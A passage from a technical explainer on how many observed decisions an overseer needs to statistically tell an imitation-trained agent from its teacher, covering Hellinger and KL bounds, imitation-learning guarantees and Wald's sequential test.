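The inverse-square rule applies when the teacher takes both actions reasonably often. When the teacher always takes the same action, the number of decisions needed grows with the inverse of the gap instead of the inverse square. For example, a single omission is enough to identify the imitator that forgets the Michelin star once in a hundred dinners, because the teacher never forgets it. The overseer never raises a false alarm, and the probability of missing the imitator after n dinners is 0.99 to the power of n, which falls below 5% after 299 dinners. An equal gap of 0.01 around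 0.50 requires about 27,000 decisions.

The inverse of the squared Hellinger distance accounts for both cases. In *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026) give it as the required number of independent samples, up to a constant factor, for error rates that sum to less than 1/10. It is about 800 for the running example, 20,000 for the gap of 0.01 around 0.50, and about 200 for the Michelin star. These figures are not exact, but an overseer can use them to decide whether to collect hundreds of decisions or tens of thousands.

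All of these figures also assume that no one has altered the record. Vallinayagam and colleagues study the case where an adversary can alter a small share of it. If the adversary could change up to 1% of the entries in the running example, then in the worst case the teacher would appear to be at 0.51 and the imitator at 0.54, and the required number of decisions would rise from 1,080 to about 3,000. At 2.5%, both could appear to be at 0.525, and no record would be long enough to tell them apart. With three possible actions, the test can fail more abruptly. Vallinayagam and colleagues construct policies for which slightly underestimating the contamination makes the calibrated test's error rates sum to nearly 1 as the record grows.

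### How fast the error rates fall

An overseer may care much more about one kind of error than the other. For example, a false alarm might end an expensive project, while a miss rate of 5% might be tolerable.

When the imitator is acting, the log likelihood ratio after n decisions is usually close to n times the KL divergence per decision. The overseer can therefore set the threshold slightly below that value and still catch the imitator nearly every time. If the threshold corresponds to a likelihood ratio of k, every history that triggers an alarm is at least k times as probable under the imitator as under the teacher. The total probability of these histories is at most 1 under the imitator, so the false alarm rate, which is their total probability under the teacher, is at most 1/k. Since k is close to exp(n × KL), the false alarm rate falls roughly like exp(−n × KL).

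This is the Chernoff–Stein rate, and no test with a fixed miss rate can improve on the exponent. If the overseer fixes the false alarm rate instead, the reverse divergence, from teacher to imitator, determines how fast the best miss rate falls. In the running example the two divergences are almost equal, at 0.00501 and 0.00503. For the Michelin star they are infinite and 0.010, so the false alarm rate is zero from the start and the miss rate falls by only 1% with each dinner.

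The probability of error falls exponentially with the number of decisions, so once the record is long enough to separate the policies at all, great certainty requires relatively few additional decisions. In the running example, cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to one in a million while keeping the miss rate at 5% raises the required number of decisions from about 1,080 to about 4,080.

Error rates fall more slowly if the overseer wants both to shrink together. Pensia and colleagues give the lemma in this form. Its exponent is the Chernoff information, which is within a constant factor of the squared Hellinger distance. Here the Chernoff information is about 0.00125 per decision, a quarter of the KL divergence, so in the long run each additional 1,840 decisions cut both error rates about tenfold.

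Asymptotic rates can be misleading at practical sample sizes. Pensia and colleagues show this with two coins, one of which never lands heads. Lowering only one of the two error rates requires more flips, but the usual formula, which divides the logarithm of the inverse error rate by the squared Hellinger distance, gives a larger number whenever either rate has to be small. In the Michelin star example, an overseer who wants a miss rate of 0.1% instead of 5% needs 688 dinners instead of 299, but can lower the false alarm rate as far as desired without any more dinners. Pensia and colleagues derive a corrected formula that is accurate up to constant factors whenever both error rates are at most 1/8.

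### Differences that shrink with time

An imitator that keeps learning while it works may behave more and more like its teacher. Suppose the teacher still picks A with probability 0.50, and the imitator's probability at decision t is 0.50 plus a gap that shrinks as t increases. For a small gap g, the KL divergence of one decision is about 2g², so how well a test can tell the two apart depends on the sum of the squared gaps.

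If the gap is 0.2/t, the imitator picks A with probability 0.70 the first time, 0.60 the second time and 0.52 the tenth time. Decision t adds about 0.08/t² nats of divergence, which shrinks so fast that the total never exceeds 0.134 nats, however long the record. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between the histories stays below 0.26, so the two error rates always sum to at least 0.74. An overseer who saw only the first choice could already reach 0.80, so even an endless record would add very little. An overseer who began recording at decision 1,001 would learn almost nothing.

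If the gap is 0.2/√t, it starts at the same 0.20 but takes 400 decisions to fall to 0.01. The divergence of decision t is about 0.08/t, and the total after n decisions is about 0.08 ln n + 0.05. This total has no upper limit, so the overseer can eventually make both error rates as small as desired. But it grows very slowly, from 0.6 nats after a thousand decisions to 1.2 after a million. It reaches 3 nats after about 10¹⁶ decisions, which would take more than 300,000 years at a thousand decisions a second. Even then, the best test errs about 11% of the time in each direction. Error rates of 5% require about 5.4 nats, which takes about 10²⁹ decisions.

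| Gap at decision t | Total KL after 1,000 decisions (nats) | Total KL after 1,000,000 decisions (nats) | Decisions for 5% errors each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.0 | 5,008 | about 1,080 |
| 0.2 divided by the fourth root of t | 5.0 | 160 | about 1,200 |
| 0.2/√t | 0.6 | 1.2 | about 10²⁹ |
| 0.2/t | 0.13 | 0.13 | impossible |

A shrinking gap also changes which test is best. Early choices are more informative than late ones, so the likelihood ratio gives them more weight, while a plain count of As weights all choices equally. With a gap of 0.2/√t, the imitator's count exceeds the teacher's by about 0.4√n on average, while the random variation is about 0.5√n. Because both grow in proportion to √n, a test based on the count misclassifies about 34% of each agent's records, however many decisions the overseer collects.

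### When the total stays finite

A theorem that Shizuo Kakutani published in 1948 explains the difference between the last two rows of the table. It concerns two endless sequences of independent choices in which neither policy ever takes an action that the other would never take. If the squared Hellinger distances between the two policies' choices have an infinite sum, some set of endless histories has probability 1 under the imitator and 0 under the teacher, so a long enough record identifies the source with as much certainty as the overseer wants. If the sum is finite, no such set exists, because any event that has probability 0 under one policy also has probability 0 under the other.

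The affinity of a whole history is the product of the affinities of its choices, and this product falls to zero exactly when the squared Hellinger distances have an infinite sum. The smallest achievable sum of error rates lies between half of the squared affinity and the affinity itself, so it falls to zero when the squared distances have an infinite sum and stays above some fixed positive level when their sum is finite. When the two policies' choice probabilities are near 0.50, the squared Hellinger distance is about half the square of the gap between them. Gaps that shrink like 1/√t are therefore just large enough to give an infinite sum, and gaps that shrink like any higher power of 1/t give a finite one.

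The criterion uses Hellinger distance because a finite total KL divergence is sufficient for a finite sum but not necessary. Consider an imitator that leaves out the Michelin star at dinner t with probability 0.01/t². The KL divergence to the teacher is infinite from the first dinner, since the teacher never leaves it out, and the Bretagnolle–Huber bound drops to zero. But the chance that the imitator ever makes this mistake is only about 1.6%. In all other cases its history is one that the teacher would have produced, and no test can tell. (This example lies outside Kakutani's theorem, because the imitator does something that the teacher never would. That is why a small part of its histories can give it away while the rest cannot.)

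For a practical test, the size of the sum matters more than whether it is finite. If an imitator keeps a gap of 0.05 for 2,000 decisions and then matches its teacher forever, the sum is finite, so nobody can identify the imitator with complete certainty. Yet an overseer who watches those 2,000 decisions is wrong only slightly more than 1% of the time. The gap of 0.2/√t has an infinite sum but is undetectable in any realistic test.

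An agent's choices usually depend on what came before. Kabanov, Liptser and Shiryaev (1977), in *On the question of absolute continuity and singularity of probability measures*, extended Kakutani's criterion to arbitrary random sequences. Mayer (2024), in *A characterization of mutual absolute continuity of probability measures*, compares the two versions. Kakutani's version uses one fixed affinity for each choice, while the extended version uses the affinity of the next choice given the history so far. The squared distances in the extended version therefore depend on the history, and their sum may be finite for one history and infinite for another.

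Huttegger and colleagues state the result for infinite sequences of two-way choices in which both actions are always possible. Every event with probability zero under the teacher also has probability zero under the imitator exactly when the sum is finite for almost all of the imitator's histories. *Equivalence-Singularity Dichotomy in Markov Measures* (Avraham-Re'em, 2021) explains that when this condition fails, the histories divide into two groups. Where the sum is infinite, the likelihood ratio grows without limit, so enough observation will identify the imitator. Where the sum is finite, the ratio settles at a finite value and further observation does not help.

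An imitator can therefore be detectable in some histories and permanently undetectable in others. Suppose the robot's first turn takes it into either the east or the west wing of the hospital, where it stays, and both policies choose each wing half the time. The policies behave identically in the east wing and differ in the west wing as in the running example. After a thousand decisions in the west wing, the overseer can be fairly sure who is steering, but decisions in the east wing never give any evidence. The two error rates therefore sum to at least 0.5, however many decisions the overseer sees. Because the chain rule averages over both wings, the total divergence still grows by 0.0025 nats per decision without limit, and an overseer who looked only at that total would wrongly expect near-certainty in the end.

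Daskalakis and colleagues give a similar example with two random walks on seven points. The points form two groups with no path between them, and the walks differ only within the first. If a walk starts in the second group, an observer can never tell which of the two it is. For Markov chains, where the next state depends only on the current one, they give a way to detect this problem in advance. They multiply the probability of each move between states under one policy by its probability under the other, and put the square roots of these products in a matrix. The matrix's largest eigenvalue gives the slowest rate at which the affinity can fall per step, whatever the starting state. It equals 1 exactly when the two chains share an identical group of states that the agent can enter but never leave. For the teacher who repeats its previous choice with probability 0.55 and the imitator who tosses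 a coin, the eigenvalue is 0.99875, the same as the affinity per decision in the running example.

Kakutani's all-or-nothing rule holds again if the agent cannot get stuck. Avraham-Re'em proves it for a large class of Markov chains in which the probability of each state does not shrink toward zero, and describes the general case as open. If the hospital robot can start again from the entrance, its overseer can more simply run several shorter episodes. Ten separate episodes of 1,000 decisions are far better evidence than one episode of 10,000, because the chance that all ten lead into the east wing is less than one in a thousand.

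## How large a difference imitation training leaves behind

The number of decisions an overseer has to record depends mainly on how much the imitator differs from its teacher. Nobody knows the size of that difference before the test, but the overseer can estimate it from how engineers trained the imitator.

In the running example, the teacher picks A with probability 0.50. Suppose engineers record n of its choices and build an imitator that picks A at the recorded rate. That rate, and so the imitator's, typically differs from 0.50 by about 0.5/√n. With 100 training choices, the typical gap is 0.05, which takes about 1,080 fresh choices to detect with 5% error rates. With 10,000 training choices, the gap is 0.005 and detection takes about 108,000. In both cases, the test needs about eleven times as many choices as the training used.

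Real imitators must learn more than one probability, and some situations may not come up in training. Both facts make the imitator easier to detect.

### Situations missing from the training records

In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) studied tasks with few enough situations for the imitator to learn each one separately. If the hospital operator always turns the same way in a given situation, an imitator that copies every recorded turn can go wrong only in situations missing from the records.

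A situation that comes up in an episode with probability p is missing from N training episodes with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that it is missing from those episodes and then comes up in a new one is p(1 − p)^N, which is never more than about 0.37/N. This chance is small for common situations because they are almost certain to be in the training episodes, and small for very rare ones because they hardly ever come up afterwards.

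Rajaraman and colleagues let the teacher's rule change from one step of the episode to the next, so the imitator has to learn each combination of situation and step. With 50 junctions and 20 turns per delivery, there are 1,000 combinations. After 10,000 recorded deliveries, the chance that a fresh delivery reaches an unrecorded combination is at most about 3.7%. If the imitator turned the wrong way every time this happened, the overseer would need about 80 fresh deliveries for a miss rate of 5%, and would never raise a false alarm. With 100,000 recorded deliveries, the overseer would need about 800.

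The paper itself is about lost reward. A single mistake can lose the reward for the rest of the episode, so the expected loss is of the order of the number of situations times the square of the episode's length, divided by N. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that no method can do better in the worst case, even if the imitator may act during training and ask the teacher what to do. Detection scales with the episode's length rather than its square, because the first mistake identifies the imitator however much reward is lost afterwards.

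They also showed that, if the teacher chooses at random, an imitator that copies the recorded frequencies has nearly the same limit on its expected loss. That result is less useful to a tester because it averages over all the training records the engineers might have collected, while the overseer has to test one particular imitator. Imitators trained on 100 choices pick A with probability 0.50 on average, but a typical one is off by 0.05. Foster and colleagues make a similar distinction by constructing a task in which, with probability at least 1/8, any imitation method leaves a loss proportional to 1/√n after n training episodes. The faster 1/n rate can therefore hold only on average.

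### The distance between whole episodes

Most imitators use one set of adjustable numbers for all situations, so learning about one situation also affects the others. Foster and colleagues analyse the usual way of training them, in which engineers choose the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable. This is log-loss copying. Suppose the engineers choose among a finite number of candidate policies and the teacher's own policy is one of them. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance between the imitator's and the teacher's distributions of whole episodes is at most

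ln(number of candidates/δ)/n,

where n is the number of training episodes. (Foster and colleagues state twice this for their unhalved distance.) A short argument gives the same limit.

1. Take a candidate whose squared distance from the teacher is h² per episode. Training can prefer it to the teacher's policy only if the recorded episodes are at least as probable under the candidate, which means a likelihood ratio of at least 1.
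2. When the teacher is acting, the square root of this ratio averages (1 − h²)^n. The chance that the ratio reaches 1 is therefore at most (1 − h²)^n, which is at most exp(−nh²).
3. If h² is above the stated limit, this chance is less than δ divided by the number of candidates. Adding up over all such candidates gives less than δ.

Training therefore picks a distant policy only when the training record itself fails to distinguish that policy from the teacher's. This is why the test needs a record that grows in proportion to the training record. After m fresh episodes, the two error rates add up to at least half of (1 − h²)^(2m). For a sum of at most 0.1, m must be at least about 0.8/h², and so at least about

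0.8n/ln(number of candidates/δ).

Suppose the operator turns left at each of the 50 junctions with one of nine probabilities, from 0.1 to 0.9. This gives 9⁵⁰ candidate policies, and the logarithm is about 113 for δ = 0.05. After 10,000 training deliveries, the squared distance is at most 0.0113 in at least 95% of training runs, and the overseer needs at least 71 fresh deliveries.

This minimum is conservative because it must hold for every set of candidates of that size. If the engineers fit d probabilities that can take any value, and each comes up often in training, the usual large-sample approximation gives an average squared distance of about d/(8n). Telling the agent from its teacher with error rates of 5% then takes about 10.8n/d fresh episodes. When there is only one probability to learn, this gives the factor of about eleven in the coin-like example.

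| Operator's rule | Training deliveries | Fresh deliveries, guaranteed minimum | Fresh deliveries, typical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rule throughout (50 probabilities) | 10,000 | 71 | 2,160 |
| Same rule throughout (50 probabilities) | 100,000 | 713 | 21,600 |
| New rule at each of 20 turns (1,000 probabilities) | 10,000 | 4 | 108 |
| New rule at each of 20 turns (1,000 probabilities) | 100,000 | 37 | 1,080 |

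Episode length does not appear in the limit. Longer deliveries give the tester more evidence, but they also gave the engineers more data to train on. Length matters only if longer episodes require a more complicated policy, as in the last two rows of the table.

Foster and colleagues found this pattern in experiments. They trained imitators of a simulated walking figure and of an Atari game player on episodes of 50 to 500 steps, and the imitators' shortfall in score did not grow with episode length. The shortfall did grow with length when a small language model had to close brackets in the right order, a task that needs a more complex policy for longer strings. These experiments measured scores, which are weak evidence of how easy the imitators were to detect. But in one training run with the walking figure, they also used sample episodes to estimate the Hellinger distance, and the imitator's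 score rose as the distance fell.

The limit does not guarantee that any test will succeed. If the only candidates pick A with probability 0.50 or 0.55, a few thousand training choices are almost certainly enough to identify the right one, and the imitator will then match the teacher exactly. But for any n, Foster and colleagues construct a task in which every method leaves an average loss of at least a constant times the episode's length, divided by n. Because the Hellinger distance limits the loss, the average squared distance in that task must also be at least a constant divided by n. Without further knowledge of the task, nobody can guarantee that the gap will close faster than 1/n.

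When an imitator can ask the teacher questions during training, its score can be a poor guide to its distance from the teacher. Foster and colleagues describe a two-step task in which the teacher's first choice follows a very complicated pattern. An imitator that learns only from records has to learn that pattern, but one that tries its own first choices and asks the teacher what to do next can instead learn to recover from them, and soon earns the teacher's full score. In the hospital, such an imitator might start down any corridor and still deliver on time, but the overseer could identify it from its first turns.

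### Teachers that the imitator cannot copy exactly

More training helps only if the imitator can represent the teacher's policy. An imitator with no memory cannot represent the policy of the earlier teacher, who repeats its previous choice with probability 0.55. The best this imitator can do is pick each action half of the time. An overseer needs about 1,080 choices to tell it from the teacher, whether the engineers trained it on a thousand choices or a billion.

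This is common in distillation, where engineers train one model, often a smaller one, to imitate another. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, analyse methods that try to minimise the KL divergence from imitator to teacher over whole episodes. After T training episodes, their method keeps this divergence, with probability at least 1 − δ, within a constant multiple of

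B × [smallest divergence any candidate can reach + ln(number of candidates/δ)/T].

Under the guarantee, the minimum number of fresh episodes a tester needs therefore grows in proportion to T at first. It levels off once the second term in the brackets is smaller than the first.

The factor B measures how unevenly the evidence is spread over episodes. Each episode that the imitator produces has a total, which is the sum of the KL divergences of its decisions. The average of the squared total must be at most B times the average total. B can grow with the length of the episode. If the operator and every candidate turn left with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, one decision contributes at most about 1.76 nats, so a B of about 35 is enough for 20 decisions, while 200 decisions might require 352. Liu and colleagues prove that the factor is unavoidable in the worst case.

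They also give a method whose bound on the squared Hellinger distance has no such factor, but a tester learns more from a bound on the KL divergence. A finite KL bound rules out any imitator that sometimes does what the teacher never does, such as the one that forgets the Michelin star.

Some common distillation methods lack this guarantee because they compare candidates on episodes that earlier versions of the imitator produced. Suppose one candidate often steers into the west wing and does badly there. A second candidate would do even worse in the west wing but almost never enters it. The second looks worse on the first candidate's episodes, so training may keep the first indefinitely. Liu and colleagues construct a case like this in which the returned policy has a large divergence even though a nearly perfect candidate was available. Their method gives less weight to situations that the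 candidate being evaluated would rarely reach.

The remaining error also depends on the teacher's feedback. If the teacher reveals its probabilities for all actions, the method has the same guarantee whether the training episodes come from the teacher or the imitator. If it reveals only the probability of the action the imitator took, the error can be larger by a factor of up to the number of possible actions, ignoring logarithmic terms. This increase could be large for a language model, which chooses among tens of thousands of word fragments at each step. Training on the teacher's own episodes avoids the increase under a somewhat stronger assumption, because the teacher's choices show what it prefers.

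### Teachers who make slips

Sriraman and colleagues consider a teacher who usually follows a good policy but, with probability η at each decision, follows some other rule. The engineers want to copy the good policy but have only records that include the slips.

Even if the engineers know how often the operator slips and what her slips look like, the guarantee for copying from records worsens by a factor of about (1 − η)^−(H+2), where H is the number of decisions in an episode. If she slips in 5% of her turns, the factor is about 3 for a delivery of 20 turns and about 32,000 for one of 200. Sriraman and colleagues prove that no method that uses only records can avoid exponential growth. Suppose the imitator can learn nothing from the rest of a delivery after a slip. At the 5% rate, only about one 200-turn record in 28,500 has no slips, so the engineers see very few good examples of the last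 turns.

The problem largely disappears if the imitator acts during training and the teacher says what it would do at each step. A slip in the teacher's answer then spoils one example and does not send the episode off course. Sriraman and colleagues propose a method of this kind, NAIL, whose squared Hellinger distance from the good policy is at most of the order of

H/(1 − η) × √(ln(number of candidates)/n).

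The bound on this difference grows only in proportion to the length of the episode, but it shrinks as 1/√n, so four times as much training only doubles the number of fresh episodes a tester is guaranteed to need. If the good policy never chooses at random and the slips are not too frequent or too concentrated on one action, a variant of the method removes the dependence on length and restores the faster 1/n rate. This variant can be used without knowing how the slips arise.

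In one experiment, the teacher was a small language model that added 31 numbers modulo 7 and wrote out its intermediate steps. Sriraman and colleagues corrupted each word fragment with probability 0.2, and after the first corruption they corrupted all the rest. Practical versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy, while copying from records and two standard distillation methods learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions with the teacher. With an uncorrupted teacher, copying from records learned fastest, as the theory of Foster and colleagues would suggest.

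An overseer in this situation has to decide whether the equivalence claim is about the operator as she actually behaves, slips included, or about the good policy. An imitator that has learned the good policy perfectly is easy to tell from an operator who slips. If her slips are recognisable and occur in 5% of her turns, she gets through 59 turns without one less than 5% of the time. An overseer who flags any record of 59 clean turns would always catch the imitator, because it never slips, and would flag the operator less than 5% of the time.

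### Learning within a single history

Unlike a delivery robot, which can start again, a travel agent cannot win back a lost client by restarting, so there are no independent training episodes to count. Cohen and colleagues designed an imitator for this setting that learns as it works and asks the teacher for help less and less often.

1. The engineers list the policies that the teacher might have and give each a starting weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The list may be infinite, for instance all sufficiently fast computer programs, with longer programs getting smaller weights.
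2. Whenever the teacher chooses an action, the imitator multiplies each policy's weight by the probability that the policy gave to that action, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Actions that the imitator chose itself do not change the weights.
3. The imitator ranks the policies by weight. It considers a policy plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that policy and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number set in advance.
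4. As in the earlier example, it takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible policy gives, and otherwise asks the teacher.

Suppose the plausible policies pick A with probability 0.50 and 0.55, and the teacher's true probability is 0.50. The imitator picks A itself with probability 0.50, picks B with probability 0.45, and asks the teacher with probability 0.05. The teacher answers A half the time, so the overall probability of A is 0.525. An observer who sees only the actions must detect a difference of 0.025, which is half the probability of asking.

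As long as the teacher's true policy remains plausible, the imitator is never more likely to choose an action itself than the teacher would be. When actions the teacher supplies on request are included, the total probability of an action is at most 1 + θ times the teacher's, where θ is the probability that the imitator asks the teacher. The imitator therefore never does anything the teacher would never do, and no single decision can raise the likelihood ratio by more than a factor of 1 + θ.

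Cohen and colleagues prove five theorems about this imitator. The first four concern its requests and its distance from the teacher. Below, w is the starting weight of the teacher's true policy.

The first theorem limits how much the imitator asks. If we cube the probability of asking at every step and add up the results over an endless history, the expected total is at most

s = (number of actions) × (24/w + 12)/α³.

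The cube appears because the imitator sees the teacher's choice only when it asks. Standard prediction theory bounds the sum of squared disagreements on the choices the imitator observes, and the chance of observing a choice adds another factor of θ.

By the second theorem, the teacher's true policy remains plausible forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. If w is one in a million and α is one in a billion, the probability is at least 99.9%. A smaller α is therefore safer, but the agent has to keep asking the teacher for longer.

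By the third theorem, the imitator's action probabilities approach the teacher's. If the true policy is always plausible, the sum of the cubed differences between them has nearly the same finite limit as the sum for requests.

The fourth theorem bounds the KL divergence from imitator to teacher over the first t steps, again if the true policy always remains plausible. The bound is a constant times t^(2/3), plus a small fixed term. The KL divergence of a single decision is at most θ. The cubes of θ add up to at most s on average, so the average θ over t steps is at most (s/t)^(1/3). Multiplying by t gives s^(1/3) × t^(2/3).

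### Finite cubes and infinite squares

The fourth theorem implies that the evidence per decision approaches zero on average, but the total may still grow without limit. Whether an infinitely long record is enough to identify the imitator depends on the sum of the squared gaps, and the theorems bound only the sum of the cubed gaps.

Suppose the gap at decision t is proportional to t^−0.4. Its cubes then shrink like t^−1.2 and have a finite sum, while its squares shrink like t^−0.8 and have an infinite sum. If the imitator in the running example starts with a gap of 0.2 that shrinks at this rate, the total divergence is about 1.2 nats after a thousand decisions and 6.0 nats after a million. An overseer who knows both policies could reach 5% errors after roughly 600,000 decisions. An overseer who started recording only after the first million decisions would need about 21 million more, so it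 matters that the record covers the period when the imitator was still learning.

If the gap shrinks like 1/t instead, both sums are finite and the overseer can never be certain. The theorems are consistent with either case, so they do not prove that detection eventually happens.

These limits are also too loose to be of much use for histories of realistic length. With two actions, a starting weight w of 0.1 for the true policy and α = 0.01, the fourth theorem limits the divergence to about 980 × t^(2/3) nats. But each decision can contribute at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and adding up these maxima gives a tighter limit until about three billion decisions have passed. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on w disappointing and do not know whether anyone can improve it. They suggest starting with a period in which the teacher makes every choice, which can quickly raise the true policy's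 weight if many of its rivals make different predictions.

### Events that the teacher makes unlikely

The fifth theorem gives a one-sided guarantee that if a bad event, such as losing all three clients, is extremely unlikely with the teacher in charge, it stays unlikely with the imitator. A good average score does not guarantee this, because a disaster can be too rare to affect the average.

Over a whole history, the likelihood ratio can grow to at most the product of all the factors 1 + θ. If the probabilities of asking added up to no more than 5 in every history, no event could be more than e⁵, or about 148, times as probable as with the teacher. But the first theorem limits requests only on average, and a rare disaster might happen mainly in histories where the imitator goes on asking for unusually long. Allowing for this makes the guarantee much weaker. Let P be the event's probability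 within t steps when the teacher acts, and let q be the probability that it happens under the imitator while the true policy remains plausible. The proof shows that

q × exp(−(t²s/q)^(1/3)) ≤ P.

As P approaches zero, q must too, but extremely slowly. With the same two actions, weight and α as before, and a history of 1,000 steps, the inequality rules out q = 1 only if P has more than 34,000 zeros after the decimal point. In practice, the inequality is mostly useful for events that the teacher would never cause. These have P = 0, and the imitator cannot cause them either while the true policy remains plausible.

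### The travel agency simulation

The imitator did far better in the travel agency simulation than these limits would suggest. Each of the three clients has four preferences with three possible values each, so the imitator began with 3¹², or 531,441, possible teacher policies. Cohen and colleagues set α to 10⁻¹⁴. With these settings, the first theorem limits the sum of cubed asking probabilities to about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but that sum could not exceed 32,768 in a run of 32,768 steps.

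The roughly 487 requests per run (standard deviation about 53) covered about 4% of the recommendations, because a client needed a restaurant in only three steps out of eight. The imitator was very cautious early on. After 1,000 steps of one run, the policy with the most support assigned a probability of 0.22 to one recommendation for the second client, while the imitator assigned it 0.11, the lowest value among the plausible policies.

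No client left in any of the twenty runs, but with so few runs, the true chance of losing a client in a run could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence.

The clients' test was also weaker than the best one available. Each client compared its own preferences with the 80 other sets it could have had. The imitator's policy matched none of these sets, because it mixed cautious choices with the teacher's answers and changed as it learned. An overseer who knew how the imitator worked could compute the likelihood ratio for that policy directly. How well this would have worked can't be determined from the theory, which only limits the total divergence to at most the expected number of requests, here about 487 nats, when about 5.4 nats can be enough for 5% errors.

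Observing the agents for longer would probably not have made them much easier to tell apart. The possible policies in the simulation differ by fixed amounts, so each answer from the teacher makes the wrong ones noticeably less plausible. Eventually only the true policy remains plausible, the imitator stops asking, and its choices match the teacher's exactly. The total divergence is then finite, so even an endless record of choices cannot identify the imitator with certainty.

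All of this assumes that the teacher's true policy is on the imitator's list. Cohen and colleagues name this assumption as a main weakness of their results, since any computer model of a real person will be wrong in some way. If every policy on the list ignores the past and the teacher tends to repeat its last choice, the plausible policies may come to agree while all of them are wrong. The imitator then stops asking, but it still differs from the teacher, and evidence of the difference builds up at a steady rate. Fewer requests therefore show only that the plausible policies agree, so the overseer still has to compare the imitator's choices with the teacher's.

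## Running the test when the teacher's action probabilities are known

This comparison is easiest when the teacher is a computer program whose action probabilities the overseer can look up. A language model qualifies if the overseer can read the probability it assigns to each token, the word or piece of a word it outputs at each step.

In the running example, the teacher picks A with probability 0.50 and the imitator with probability 0.55. A fixed-length test needs about 1,080 decisions for error rates of 5%, even when the first 200 choices are so lopsided that the rest are unlikely to change the result. A sequential test lets the overseer stop early in such cases.

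### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald published the sequential probability ratio test in 1945. It assumes that the overseer knows both policies.

1. The overseer chooses a false alarm rate α and a miss rate β. The upper threshold is (1 − β)/α and the lower threshold is β/(1 − α). With 5% for each error rate, the thresholds are 19 and 1/19.
2. The likelihood ratio starts at 1. After each decision, the overseer multiplies it by the imitator's probability of the action taken, divided by the teacher's.
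3. If the ratio reaches the upper threshold, the overseer stops and concludes that the imitator was acting. If it reaches the lower threshold, the overseer stops and concludes that the teacher was acting. Otherwise the overseer observes another decision.

The thresholds follow from the error rates. Any history that ends at the upper threshold is at least 19 times as probable under the imitator as under the teacher. If the total probability of these histories is 0.95 under the imitator, it is at most 0.05 under the teacher. The same reasoning gives the lower threshold, with the imitator and teacher swapped. Because the ratio usually ends a little past a threshold, the actual error rates differ slightly from the chosen ones, but neither can exceed 1/19, or 5.3%.

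In the running example, the overseer only has to count As. The ratio reaches 19 when the count exceeds 52.5% of the number of choices so far by about 14.7, and falls to 1/19 when the count is about 14.7 below that level. After 400 choices, the overseer flags the agent at 225 As, clears it at 195, and keeps watching if the count is in between.

When the imitator is acting, the log ratio ends near 2.94 in 95% of runs and near −2.94 in the rest, so its average final value is about 2.65. It rises by about 0.0050 per decision, so a run takes about 530 decisions on average, half as many as the fixed-length test. The average number of decisions is about the same when the teacher is acting. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer decisions on average, whichever agent is acting.

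The test takes longest when the agent matches neither hypothesis. If it picks A with probability 0.525, the ratio has almost no tendency to rise or fall. A run then takes nearly 900 decisions on average, and the overseer reaches each verdict about half the time.

### A test that only raises alarms

An overseer who only needs to detect the imitator can drop the lower threshold and flag the agent once the ratio reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a false alarm rate of 5%. This one-sided test never concludes that the agent is the teacher, but in the running example it always flags the imitator eventually.

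The earliest possible alarm comes after 32 As in a row. Runs with the imitator last about 610 decisions on average, but half end within about 460, and 13% last longer than the 1,080 decisions used by the fixed-length test.

An ordinary test raises too many false alarms if the overseer repeats it after every decision. Suppose the overseer flags the agent whenever its share of As is more than 1.96 standard errors from 0.50. The false alarm rate is about 5% if the overseer checks once. It rises to about 19% if the overseer checks after every 100 choices, up to 1,000, because even the teacher would have ten chances to look unusual by luck. With no limit on the number of checks, a false alarm is certain eventually.

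The likelihood ratio does not have this problem, as a short proof shows.

1. Suppose the teacher is acting. After any history, the ratio's next multiplier is imitator(a)/teacher(a) with probability teacher(a). Its expected value is the sum of the imitator's probabilities over the actions that the teacher might take, which is at most 1.
2. The ratio therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one unit and never gets better than fair odds. Over a limited number of bets, no rule for when to stop can raise the gambler's expected money above 1.
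3. Let the overseer stop when the ratio reaches 1/α, or after N decisions if that never happens. The ratio is at least 1/α in every false alarm and never negative otherwise, so its expected value is at least 1/α times the probability of a false alarm. Since the expected value is at most 1, that probability is at most α.
4. This is true for every N, so it remains true if the overseer never stops watching.

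The result is called Ville's inequality, after Jean Ville, who proved it in 1939. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains it with the example of a gambler who makes a sequence of fair bets and has at most a 50% chance of ever doubling the starting money. Ville called it the theorem of gamblers' ruin, according to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022).

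The overseer may therefore stop for any reason, including a lack of money, and resume later. If the ratio was 8 when the money ran out, new decisions only have to raise it by a factor of 2.5.

An e-process is any running measure of evidence that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 under the null hypothesis, no matter when the overseer stops. The likelihood ratio is the simplest example. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives Ville's inequality for all e-processes, so an overseer can use any of them with the same threshold of 1/α.

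The actual false alarm rate is usually below α. In the running example, no single choice raises the ratio by more than a factor of 1.1, so the ratio is between 20 and 22 when an alarm occurs, and the false alarm rate is between 4.5% and 5%. The gap between the actual rate and α is larger when the overseer has a deadline. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (de la Peña, Ly and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.50 or 0.60 and is flipped at most 150 times. With a threshold of 20, the false alarm rate is only 2.95%, and the test catches the biased coin 64% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 13.15 raises these figures to 4.99% and 71%. But the lower threshold is valid only up to flip 150, and if the overseer kept flipping, the false alarm rate would rise to about 7%.

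### The limit on speed

Suppose that a test has a false alarm rate of at most α and always catches the imitator eventually. If every decision contributes the same KL divergence, then

average number of decisions when the imitator acts ≥ ln(1/α) / KL per decision.

For the running example at 5%, this is 2.996/0.00501, or about 600 decisions. The proof compares the whole record with one fact about it.

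1. When the test stops, the record has accumulated a total divergence equal to the average number of decisions times the KL divergence of each.
2. Suppose the overseer discards everything except the fact that an alarm occurred. The imitator causes an alarm with probability 1 and the teacher with probability at most α, so the divergence that remains is at least ln(1/α).
3. Discarding information can never increase the divergence, so the total in step 1 is at least ln(1/α).

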